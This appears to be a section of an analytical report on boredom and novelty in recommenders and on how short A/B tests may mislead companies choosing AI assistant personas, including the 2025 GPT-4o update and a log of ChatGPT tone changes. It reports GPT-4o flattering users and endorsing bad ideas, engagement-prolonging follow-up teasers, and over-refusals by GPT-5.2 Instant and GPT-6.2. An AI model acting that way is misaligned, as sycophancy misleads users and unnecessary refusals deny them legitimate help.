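*Just in Time Recommendations* (Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea to predict when someone will want to hear a song again. Its model assumes that each song is in one of two hidden states for each listener. In the "sensitization" state the listener plays it at short intervals, and in the "boredom" state at long ones. The model infers the current state from past gaps between plays and estimates how long that state will last.

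They trained the model on three months of listening by 687 people and tested it on the fourth month. Listeners played an average of 16.4% of the ten songs it recommended for each session, compared with 13.3% for a model that favoured recent plays. The advantage was proportionally larger for songs that listeners had been neglecting, at 5.1% compared with 2.2%. These songs made up about three-quarters of the familiar songs people played, so a service that recommends only current favourites would miss much of what its users want to hear.

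But Kapoor and colleagues inferred boredom from gaps, without asking people how they felt. Someone who stops playing a workout playlist may have injured a knee. *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) raises a more general problem. Its model of repeated choices does not include boredom, yet it reproduces the pattern in which people apparently grow bored with something before abandoning it. Suppose listeners choose songs by copying their own recent choices. If they happen to play a song less this week, they will have fewer plays of it to copy next week, and it may disappear by chance. Anyone looking back from the last play would see what looked like fading interest, even though the listener had never tired of the song.

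Kapoor's evidence that people come back is less open to this objection. She compared real listeners with simulated ones, including some who chose at random and some who favoured recent choices. After long absences, the real listeners' rate of return rose relative to every simulated group's.

Kapoor also measured how much novelty people sought in each session. On two music services, an average of 43% to 46% of the artists in a session were outside the listener's recent favourites, although this includes artists the listener had played before but not for weeks. The share varied between people and between sessions. It was higher when the model estimated that a listener had lost interest in their usual artists, and including these estimates reduced the error in predicting novelty-seeking on Last.fm by about 10%. This supports the premise, at least for music, that people who tire of something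 familiar look for something else. The evidence is partly circular, though, because someone who is exploring new artists will necessarily leave longer gaps between plays of the old ones.

### Do people stay longer when they get more variety?

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as a point in a space where songs that often share a playlist are close together, then measured how spread out each user's songs were, from "specialists", whose songs lie close together, to "generalists", whose songs lie far apart.

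The researchers checked whether people who were paying users in July 2018 were still active a year later. The table compares groups who listened about equally often, and shows how many percentage points each group's share of still-active users was above or below the average for all users.

| Outcome after a year | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Left Spotify (least active subscribers) | +30 | +5 |
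| Left Spotify (highly active subscribers) | +3 | −7 |
| Began paying (most active free users) | +3 | +38 |

These are large differences, but they don't show that variety makes people stay. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that devoted music fans may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. How widely people listen also seems fairly stable. Listeners' diversity scores in one month correlated at 0.72 with their scores a month later and at 0.56 a year later. If variety relieved a boredom that builds up in everyone, we might expect more specialists to become generalists over time.

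The Spotify team also ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 free users that tested relevance rather than variety. Ordering playlists by similarity to a listener's taste, rather than by popularity, increased plays by 26% among specialists and by 10% among generalists, who have broader tastes.

An experiment at YouTube is better evidence that variety itself helps. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube diversified the recommendations on its home page for more than four months. The number of people who watched at least one video a day went up, and the effect grew over time. It may have grown because a narrow selection gradually tires people, or because users slowly learned that the home page was worth checking.

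Experiments on exploration, which means showing content whose appeal is uncertain, need more careful interpretation. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, reserved places for new and little-known videos on a short-video service with billions of users. They divided both the users and the videos between versions with and without exploration, because a video that one group discovered would otherwise have become popular with the other. Over three months, about 50% more videos went on to win a large audience with exploration than without it. They note that exploration often looks neutral or harmful in ordinary tests because people initially engage less with uncertain content. However, their result is mainly about finding good videos that nobody had noticed, which would be valuable even if no user were bored.

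People don't seem to value newness alone. *What Is Serendipity?*, a 2025 interview study, concludes that a recommendation feels serendipitous only if it is fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, so an unfamiliar video that is merely odd would not qualify.

### How an algorithm can allow for satiation

Most recommenders treat a user's tastes as fixed. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to drop this assumption in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward each time. In a rebounding bandit, an option's reward falls as the algorithm keeps choosing it and recovers while the algorithm chooses other options.

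The reward from showing an item is *b* − *λs*, where *b* is its value when fresh, *s* is how satiated the user is with it, and *λ* is how much satiation matters. After each turn, *s* becomes *γ*(*s* + 1) if the algorithm showed the item and *γs* if it did not. The number *γ* lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that satiation fades slowly. (The full model also adds random noise.)

Suppose a song has *b* = 10, *λ* = 4 and *γ* = 0.5. If the algorithm plays it every time, the rewards are 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, eventually levelling off at 6. Alternating between two such songs gives about 8.7 per play in the long run, and rotating three gives about 9.4. Leqi and colleagues prove that when all items have the same parameters, it is optimal to always choose the item with the highest current reward, which results in cycling through them. When items differ, it can be better to stop recommending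 a favourite for a while before the user tires of it, much as in the boredom model for fashion cycles.

The algorithm has to estimate *γ* and *λ*, which describe how easily people get bored, by showing each item repeatedly and measuring how the reward falls. This process itself bores people a little. The algorithm also needs a reward that reflects enjoyment, but a platform usually has only clicks and viewing time.

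### When people use a service more but value it less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a platform can misread its users even if the company running it sincerely wants to make them happy. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

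In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets value from each item until it has had enough, and after every item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. The impulsive side has a probability *p* of continuing to the next item regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". If an item is worth *v* on average and the user could get *W* from doing something else, then

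expected items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the time they spend unable to stop. If the expected value falls below zero, the user stops visiting. The table uses *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Value to the user |
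|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

When visits to a platform grow from five items to nine, the platform can't tell from their length whether users are better off. If it keeps making its content more moreish, or harder to stop consuming, engagement rises until people suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, users get no net value at the level that maximizes engagement.

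This is a theoretical result, but Facebook has seen something similar. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality filters, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues consulted experts from 15 platforms, who thought such reversals were rare, but more common when a change affects the quality of content.

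Platforms still rely heavily on engagement. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix's recommendations accounted for 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing, and the system optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members will stay. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people whether they would come back for similar content, and found that the answers predicted retention better than answers to other survey questions.

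### Is a persona more like a song or a streaming service?

A recommender system changes the items it shows but leaves the service around them much the same, whereas an assistant's persona is present in every answer, whatever the topic. This difference supports two opposite predictions.

One prediction is that varied content satisfies the demand for novelty and the persona can stay as it is. YouTube got more people to watch daily by diversifying its videos, without changing its own character. An assistant's users supply much of the variety themselves by asking about something different each time. If people tire mainly of what they are paying attention to, someone absorbed in a tax problem may hardly notice the assistant's manner, and so may not tire of it. Redden's example of shoppers who switched flavours of crisps more often than brands also fits this prediction.

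The other prediction is that users tire of a constant voice because they never get a break from it. Suppose a user rotates through 20 topics with one assistant, and satiation fades by a tenth with each conversation (*γ* = 0.9). In the rebounding bandit, satiation with each topic settles at about 0.14 by the time the user returns to it, while satiation with the persona settles at 9, about 65 times as high. The persona would then reduce the user's enjoyment more than a topic does, unless sensitivity to repetition (*λ*) were at least 65 times lower for manner than for subject matter. Nobody has measured this sensitivity.

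Even if the second prediction is right, boredom with the persona would level off. In this example, it reaches 90% of its final level after about 22 conversations. Whether users then want a different persona depends on how much they still enjoy the old one.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some evidence that changing the subject isn't enough. Participants had a new conversation each weekday, yet their ratings of the friendly versions fell by about 3 points out of 100 over the month. But they kept to either personal matters or politics, a much narrower range of subjects than most people discuss with an assistant.

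The argument about engagement carries over best to assistants, because it doesn't depend on what the platform is changing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they use short tests to judge changes to the model or system prompt. An assistant that ends every reply with a tempting offer to continue could be moreish in this sense. Use is also harder to interpret for an assistant than for a video site, since a long conversation may mean that the first answer was wrong. If boredom with a persona works as in this model, a company might see no decline in use until people leave.

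The findings about individual differences may also carry over. If each user's appetite for variety in personas is as stable as it is in music, any schedule of changes to the default will be too fast for some users and too slow for others. The link between diverse listening and retention is much less relevant, because a person can listen to many kinds of music without ever wanting Spotify itself to behave differently. The benefits of exploring unknown videos don't transfer, because a company has only a few personas to offer and can test each one before release.

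Recommenders can also respond to boredom one person at a time. If Spotify wrongly concludes that someone is tired of a song, that listener loses three minutes and can play the song again. A company that wrongly concludes that users are tired of its assistant's default persona changes it for everyone, including new users.

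## Could release tests mistake newness for improvement?

A company may keep changing its assistant's persona even if users never ask for a change. Before a release, it usually runs a short A/B test on a small group of users. If users like the new version partly because it is new, the company will overrate it and may replace a persona that users would have preferred in the long run.

Engineers call a temporary gain of this kind a novelty effect. A primacy effect is the opposite, a temporary loss because users are accustomed to the old version. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) gives examples of both. When a website changes its navigation, experienced users are slower until they learn the new layout, so the old one looks better than it is. When a link on Microsoft's MSN home page started opening Hotmail in a new tab, users clicked it several times,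 probably out of surprise. The extra clicks soon faded, but a smaller benefit remained, so Microsoft kept the change.

A change can cause a novelty effect even if people don't enjoy it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. The increase shrank rapidly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the test early. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, and then tried the one next to it to see if that was broken too. Similarly, an assistant with a new persona might receive more messages in its first week because users keep asking it to talk the way it used to.

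### Six successful tests and a worse persona

Suppose users rate an assistant on a 100-point scale, and a new persona gains 2 points from being new. The gain halves every 7 days, so after *t* days it is 2 × 0.5^(*t*/7). Its average over a 14-day test is

(2/14) × (7/ln 2) × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.1 points

A persona that is really 0.5 points worse than the old one will therefore appear about 0.6 points better, and the company will release it. If it does this six times, waiting long enough between releases for the newness to wear off, users will end up 3 points worse off, even though the gains measured in the six tests add up to about 3.5 points.

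Longer tests reduce the error, but slowly.

| Length of test | Average difference from the old persona |
|---|---|
| 7 days | +0.9 |
| 14 days | +0.6 |
| 28 days | +0.2 |
| 42 days | about 0 |
| 84 days | −0.3 |
| True long-run difference | −0.5 |

Ignoring the first week of the 14-day test would also help, but the worse persona would still appear 0.2 points better.

A primacy effect reverses the bias. If a new persona loses 2 points at first because it is unfamiliar, and the loss fades at the same rate, one that is really 0.5 points better will appear about 0.6 points worse. The company will then keep a default it should have replaced. Tests push a company towards change only if curiosity about new personas outweighs attachment to old ones during the test, and the balance may differ from one release to the next.

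Six bad releases in a row would be unusual, because a company that tries many personas should find some good ones. But Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved what they were meant to improve. Suppose the true effects of a company's candidate personas are spread evenly from −2 to +1, so that a third are improvements. An accurate test would pass only that third, with an average gain of 0.5 points. With the novelty effect in the example, every candidate above about −1.1 would pass. These make up 69% of the candidates, and their average true effect is almost zero, so the company would change its persona about twice as often without making users better off on average.

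The same bias could make a company alternate between two equally good personas, even if no users were dissatisfied with the one they had. A dry persona might replace a warm one because it is new. Two years later, the warm persona might win a release test for the same reason, because it would feel new again to long-time users and be new to anyone who had joined since.

These numbers are invented, and a novelty effect for personas could be much smaller or last much longer. But in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly versions lost most of their early lead, which suggests that a first-week test could overrate a warmer persona.

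### How to detect a fading effect

A company can check whether the new version's lead shrinks during a test, but chance can produce convincing trends. Kohavi and colleagues found that most suspected novelty and primacy effects at Microsoft were statistical artefacts. One of their charts compares two groups that had the same version. The measured effect starts well below zero and climbs steadily for four days, as if users were getting used to a change. The first day's result was low by chance, and the running average moved back towards zero as more data arrived.

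Sadeghi and colleagues propose a more careful check, which compares how much each group changes:

*δ* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the average results for the group with the new version in the first and second periods, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the averages for the group with the old version. Suppose the old persona scores 70 in the first week and 71 in the second because a holiday has put everyone in a better mood. The new persona in the example would score about 70.9 and then 71.2. Its score has risen, but *δ* is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so its lead has shrunk by 0.7 points. In the third week it would lose about 0.4 more and fall behind the old one. From these figures, the company could estimate that the loss halves each week and that the new persona will end up 0.5 points worse.

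The method shows that an effect is changing but not why. For example, Sadeghi and colleagues applied it to a Microsoft application that greeted some users with a special page after an update. Views of the regular page fell by 5.1% in the first three days, but by the third week the drop was only 1.2%, too small to distinguish from chance. They treat the shrinking drop as users learning, but much of it may have been automatic, since the special page replaced the regular one only the first time someone opened the application. Seasonal changes can also look like learning if they affect the two versions differently.

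*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to isolate what users learn, both developed for adverts on Google's search page. In the first, two groups see different versions for months, and then both see the same version. If one group still clicks on adverts less often, the difference must come from what its members experienced before.

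That result is available only at the end, so the second method adds a group whose members change every day. Each day, Google gives the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally have the old one, and compares them with people who have had the new version all along. Both groups see the same thing that day, but the second group has had it longer. Across ten changes to the adverts, people's willingness to click gradually approached a new level, following roughly the same kind of curve as the fading gain in the example.

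Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that Google's users learned how far to trust adverts, becoming less inclined to click after seeing poor ones and more inclined after seeing good ones. A company that relied on short tests might conclude that more adverts always bring in more money. Google instead cut the number on its mobile search page by about half over two years, and reported that both users and the business benefited.

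These studies usually took about three months. Google's team used them to build models that predict long-run effects from short-run data, but found changes to the user interface much harder to model than changes to adverts. A persona is probably more like an interface than an advert. The daily samples would also be awkward for an assistant, because people would certainly notice if it became sarcastic for a day, whereas they might miss a slightly different set of adverts.

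### How often are short tests wrong?

Short tests usually lead to the right decision, at least for ordinary websites and apps. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues found no test at Microsoft in which novelty or primacy turned a clear gain into a clear loss, or the reverse. Effects more often shrink without changing direction. When Pinterest tried notification badges, for instance, the increase in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%.

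The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform throws away the first few days of data as a precaution. Companies rarely run long tests and tend to stop those with very large effects, good or bad, so evidence about long-run effects is scarce and somewhat selective.

Novelty may distort tests of personas more than tests of most other features. A faulty payment page is so much worse than a working one that newness hardly affects the result. But two well-written personas might differ very little in the long run, so even a small novelty effect could decide which one wins the test.

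The effect of a change in content quality can also reverse over time, as happened when Facebook removed some of its filters. YouTube once demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. An assistant's flattery might have the opposite effect, pleasing people at first but making them trust it less later.

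### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known mistake with a persona was an update to GPT-4o that had looked good in a test. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly afterwards, says the company was trying to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". The new version praised users extravagantly, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential.

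OpenAI gave a longer explanation on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training probably pushed the model further towards flattery.

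The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process did not yet include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns.

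Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report more about those results, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for A/B tests, and the standout was one that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it each day. The reporters don't say how large either advantage was, but they say that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and flattered users too much, and three employees recalled a Slack channel about the problem.

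Complaints started as soon as HH was released, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the flattery. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, GG, which dated from late March. The return took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon acknowledged that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

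Another weakness of release tests is that they usually compare whole models. If a new model is 5 points more useful and its persona is 0.5 points worse, users will prefer it overall and the test will show a gain of 4.5 points. Nobody will notice that the persona got worse unless someone tests it separately.

OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This was a failure of short-term measurement, but there is no good evidence that it was a novelty effect. A novelty effect would mean that the users who liked HH in the test came to like it less as they got used to it, and OpenAI has published nothing to show that they did. The complaints also came within hours or days, when HH was still new.

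A longer test might not have helped. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the appeal of a sycophantic AI hardly faded. If HH's users were similar, HH might have kept winning on users' preferences and on how many came back each day, for as long as OpenAI measured them. OpenAI had no direct test for sycophancy, but then promised to add one.

Test users may also have known less than the people who complained. Someone in a small test who hears that their business plan is brilliant can't easily tell that ChatGPT is saying this to everyone. Once the update reached all users, social media filled with examples of terrible ideas that ChatGPT had called genius. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes ChatGPT suddenly becoming the "biggest fan" of the writer and everyone else. People value praise less once they know that everyone is getting it, and a small private test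 can't measure this effect.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. With less than three months to meet that goal, it is difficult to wait for long-term results.

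### Why ratings of single replies have the same problem

Companies also train models on people's choices between individual replies, which cover an even shorter period than a two-week test. Suppose opening an answer with a certain kind of joke adds 1 point to its value the first time someone reads one. The joke's value falls by 0.25 points with each further reading until it levels off at −0.5. Someone new to the joke who compares a reply that has it with an otherwise identical reply will prefer the one with the joke. For someone who reads 20 such replies, the jokes lower the value of each reply by about 0.24 points on average. If the company trains the model on the first person's choice, the model will learn to make the joke, and its replies will be worse for the second person.

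First impressions won in one comparison on LM Arena, a website where people judge answers from two unnamed models. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it had released. One Useful Thing shows that version's answer to a request for a riddle whose solution is 3.145. The answer was long, full of emojis and praised the challenge, but the riddle made no sense. The judge still preferred it to Claude's duller but correct answer. Someone who had to read such replies all day might choose differently.

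*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combined ratings of replies with short release tests. The models play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators read a conversation and rank alternative versions of the latest reply by how engaging they are. These rankings supply the main reward signal. Meta also predicts users' behaviour, such as whether they will send another message within ten minutes. It then compares each new model with a baseline in a 7-day A/B test. Seven of the eight models Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

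This resembles the example of six successful tests, although it doesn't show that Meta made the same mistake. Nie and colleagues report that engagement also kept rising over the longer term, which would be surprising if every gain had been temporary. Their annotators also mark "templated" replies, which repeat a pattern or phrase across messages or conversations. This should catch some of the habits that people tire of, if the annotator has read enough conversations to recognise them. The team also filters out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score replies higher just for being longer or having more emojis.

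Ratings from regular users have a different bias. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may be sick of its catchphrases, and their thumbs-down could reflect that long experience. But if the company then shows them one reply in the usual style and one in a new style, they may pick the new one partly because they are tired of whatever the current model does most. Training on many such choices could push each model's style away from its predecessor's even if no style is better in the long run, though nobody has measured whether this happens.

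### What a longer comparison could show

A company could reduce these errors by keeping a small random group of users on the old persona for six months after a release, to see whether the new persona's lead lasts. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. At least seven of the platforms they cover have run some tests of single features for three months or more.

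A large service could easily find enough people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a company needs about 40,000 ratings in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a group of 40,000 would have been less than 0.01% of them.

One group of users could also stay on the original persona through several releases. After the six releases in the example, they would be 3 points happier than everyone else, a much larger difference than the half-point loss from any single release. This would show that the releases together had made users less happy, though not which ones had caused the drop.

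For an easier check, Kohavi and colleagues suggest looking only at new users, who aren't used to the old version. This removes the advantage a new persona gets from being a change. But both personas are new to these users, so a short test will still miss any difference in how quickly the personas lose their appeal.

A short test also overrepresents heavy users, because people who rarely open the app may not appear in it. If newness wears off with use, someone who opens the assistant twice in a fortnight will still be forming a first impression when the test ends, while a heavy user may already be bored. The average result will depend on the mix of light and heavy users.

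Longer tests can also mislead, since unhappy users may leave before the end. Suppose 90 users rate a persona 7 out of 10 and 10 users rate it 2, for an average of 6.5. If the 10 leave, the average rises to 7 although nobody likes the persona more. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) proposes estimating the long-term effect on users' behaviour together with the effect on how much they will use the service in future, so that a company counts the loss of users who quit.

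For an assistant, the comparison would also have to separate the persona from the model. People who stayed on last year's model might rate it lower just because it is less capable. The company would need to give the same new model both the old and new personas. It could do this roughly by changing the system prompt, or more faithfully by training the model twice, which costs more.

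## How have default personalities changed since 2025?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner about once a month between March 2025 and December 2026. ChatGPT became warmer in the second half of 2025 and more restrained in early 2026. OpenAI also repeatedly tried to cut emojis, bullet points and unnecessary detail from its responses.

The table shows how OpenAI described each change and the reason it gave. Most entries come from *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026), OpenAI's running list of changes to ChatGPT. Instant models answer quickly, without reasoning at length first.

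| Date | Model | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Mar 2025 | GPT-4o | Slightly more concise, with fewer emojis and nested headings | None |
| 25 Apr 2025 | GPT-4o | More proactive in guiding conversations | To feel more intuitive |
| 29 Apr 2025 | GPT-4o | Return to the previous version | Overly agreeable answers |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | New default, described as clear and neutral | None about tone |
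| 15 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and more familiar | Users found it too reserved |
| 3 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | More supportive towards people in distress | To calm them and direct them to help |
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer and more conversational | To be more enjoyable to talk to |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Same warm tone, with clearer structure | To be more useful for work and learning |
| 22 Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with tone adapted to context | To make exchanges more natural |
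| 10 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded | To improve style and quality |
| 3 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less moralising, fewer assumptions about feelings | Users' feedback |
| 16 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers for further answers | To improve the tone of follow-ups |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct, with fewer emojis and follow-up questions | To reduce clutter |
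| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bulleted answers | To be easier to read |
| 24 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better conversation, less templated formatting, more restraint | To help with advice, plans and shopping |
| 6 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused, with less formatting and more willingness to correct users | To suit a wide range of everyday uses |
| 7 Oct 2026 | GPT-6 | Answers can include visuals and interactive tools | None about tone |
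| Late Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Rarely uses people's names | Earlier overuse |
| Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Uses names again | OpenAI had overcorrected |

The reasons in the table don't include users growing tired of a personality they used to like. When OpenAI cites feedback about tone, the complaint is that ChatGPT was too reserved or too preachy.

### Warmer, then more restrained

OpenAI updated GPT-5 to be warmer eight days after its launch. The company said the difference should feel subtle, and gave examples such as "Good question", "Great start" and a brief acknowledgement of the user's circumstances. It found no increase in sycophancy over the earlier version in internal tests. The announcement includes no comparable result for warmth, and the evidence that GPT-5 was colder at launch is mostly users' impressions.

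GPT-5.1 continued in the same direction. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be "more enjoyable to talk to", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). GPT-5.2 was supposed to keep the new tone, and in January 2026 OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to make it even more conversational.

The direction changed in February, when OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone. Altman called it "Not a huge change", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5.2 Instant's tone could feel "cringe", because it was overbearing or made unwarranted assumptions about what users wanted or felt. It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

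That phrase may have come from an earlier improvement. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to calm people in distress with "supportive and grounding" language. If GPT-5.2 kept this language and used it with people who were only asking a question, it would sound much as OpenAI described. This is only a guess, since OpenAI hasn't made the connection.

OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's answer begins with "you're not broken". OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant "jumps straight into the answer" instead. But the new answer also begins with reassurance that there usually isn't anything wrong with people who struggle to date there, and one of its later headings is "You might not be the problem". The new answer has nine numbered points, up from six. If this pair is typical, the model's manner changed less than the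 announcement suggests.

It isn't clear that GPT-5.3 was less warm. An assistant can stop guessing at people's emotions and still be friendly. OpenAI did not say it wanted a colder model, and it reminded users they could adjust warmth and enthusiasm in the settings.

OpenAI also said in March that it was working to keep ChatGPT's personality more consistent across updates. The table has eight later entries, so the changes did not become much less frequent. Most concern length, layout or names, and none clearly makes ChatGPT much warmer or colder. Its warmth may have become more stable, or OpenAI may just have been announcing other things.

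### Repeated cuts to emojis and formatting

Nearly all the announced changes to formatting were toward plainer responses. OpenAI reported fewer emojis or simpler formatting in March 2025, twice in May 2026, and again in June and August. The only possible exception is GPT-5.2, which early testers praised for more clearly structured explanations.

A company that keeps cutting the same habits may have cut further each time, or the habits may have returned with each new model. The release notes would look the same in both cases, because a company is more likely to announce that it has fixed a habit than that the habit has come back.

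For example, suppose an assistant uses 10 emojis in every 100 replies and an update cuts this to 7. The next model uses 12, and an update cuts this to 9. The one after that uses 14, and an update cuts this to 11. The company has truthfully announced three reductions, but the assistant uses more emojis than it did at the start.

OpenAI's own samples make it plausible that a new model can use more emojis without the announcement mentioning it. When someone asks about the biggest signing of the baseball offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant's answer has four emojis and GPT-5.3 Instant's has seven. GPT-5.3's poem about a retiring postman ends with a mailbox emoji, while the older model's poem has no emojis. The GPT-5.3 announcement doesn't mention any increase. Two months later, OpenAI presented fewer unnecessary emojis as an improvement in GPT-5.5 Instant. A few samples can't establish how often either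 model used emojis, but they show why counting emojis is more reliable than relying on announcements.

The same baseball answer from GPT-5.3 ends with "If you want, I can also explain" and a hint that the explanation is interesting. Within two weeks, OpenAI updated the model to use fewer phrases such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May, OpenAI also cut unnecessary follow-up questions.

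This might count as a reversal, since OpenAI had tried to make GPT-4o more proactive in April 2025. But it withdrew that update within days because the model was sycophantic, so the later teasers may have come from something else.

The trend toward caution may also have reversed. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. When asked to calculate the trajectory of an arrow over a very long distance, it declined to help with hitting a real target and offered a general physics lesson instead. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked for details such as the arrow's mass and the distance.

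In November 2026, GPT-6.2 moved slightly the other way. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) reports from OpenAI's system card (a document on a model's tests and risks) that the model refuses legitimate requests a little more often. It also keeps more closely to OpenAI's defaults, even when users are allowed to depart from them. GPT-6.2 could still be much more permissive than GPT-5.2 was, if these small increases in refusals followed a large decrease.

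### When ChatGPT stopped using people's names

In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT addressed them by name at the start of nearly every reply. By late November, others were complaining that it never used their names. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how OpenAI caused the second problem while trying to fix the first.

The new complaints followed the release of GPT-6.2. One user on X reported that ChatGPT had not addressed them by name in six conversations, even though it had their name and preferences. Users on Reddit reported the same. ChatGPT told some of them that it had instructions to avoid names unless a user explicitly asked it to use them. In one case, it remembered a user's preferred nickname but called them by generic pet names instead.

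In early December, OpenAI began rolling out a fix. Justin Bleuel, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that the company had asked "the previous model to use names less often" and had "admittedly, overcorrected".

Bleuel's explanation suggests that the instruction may have suited one model better than the next. Suppose a model uses the person's name in 90% of its replies, and an instruction cuts this by four-fifths, to 18%, which might be about right. If the next model would use names in only 20% of replies without the instruction, the same cut would leave 4%. A model that followed the instruction more strictly would use names even less, and Schock reports that GPT-6.2 follows instructions more reliably. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation.

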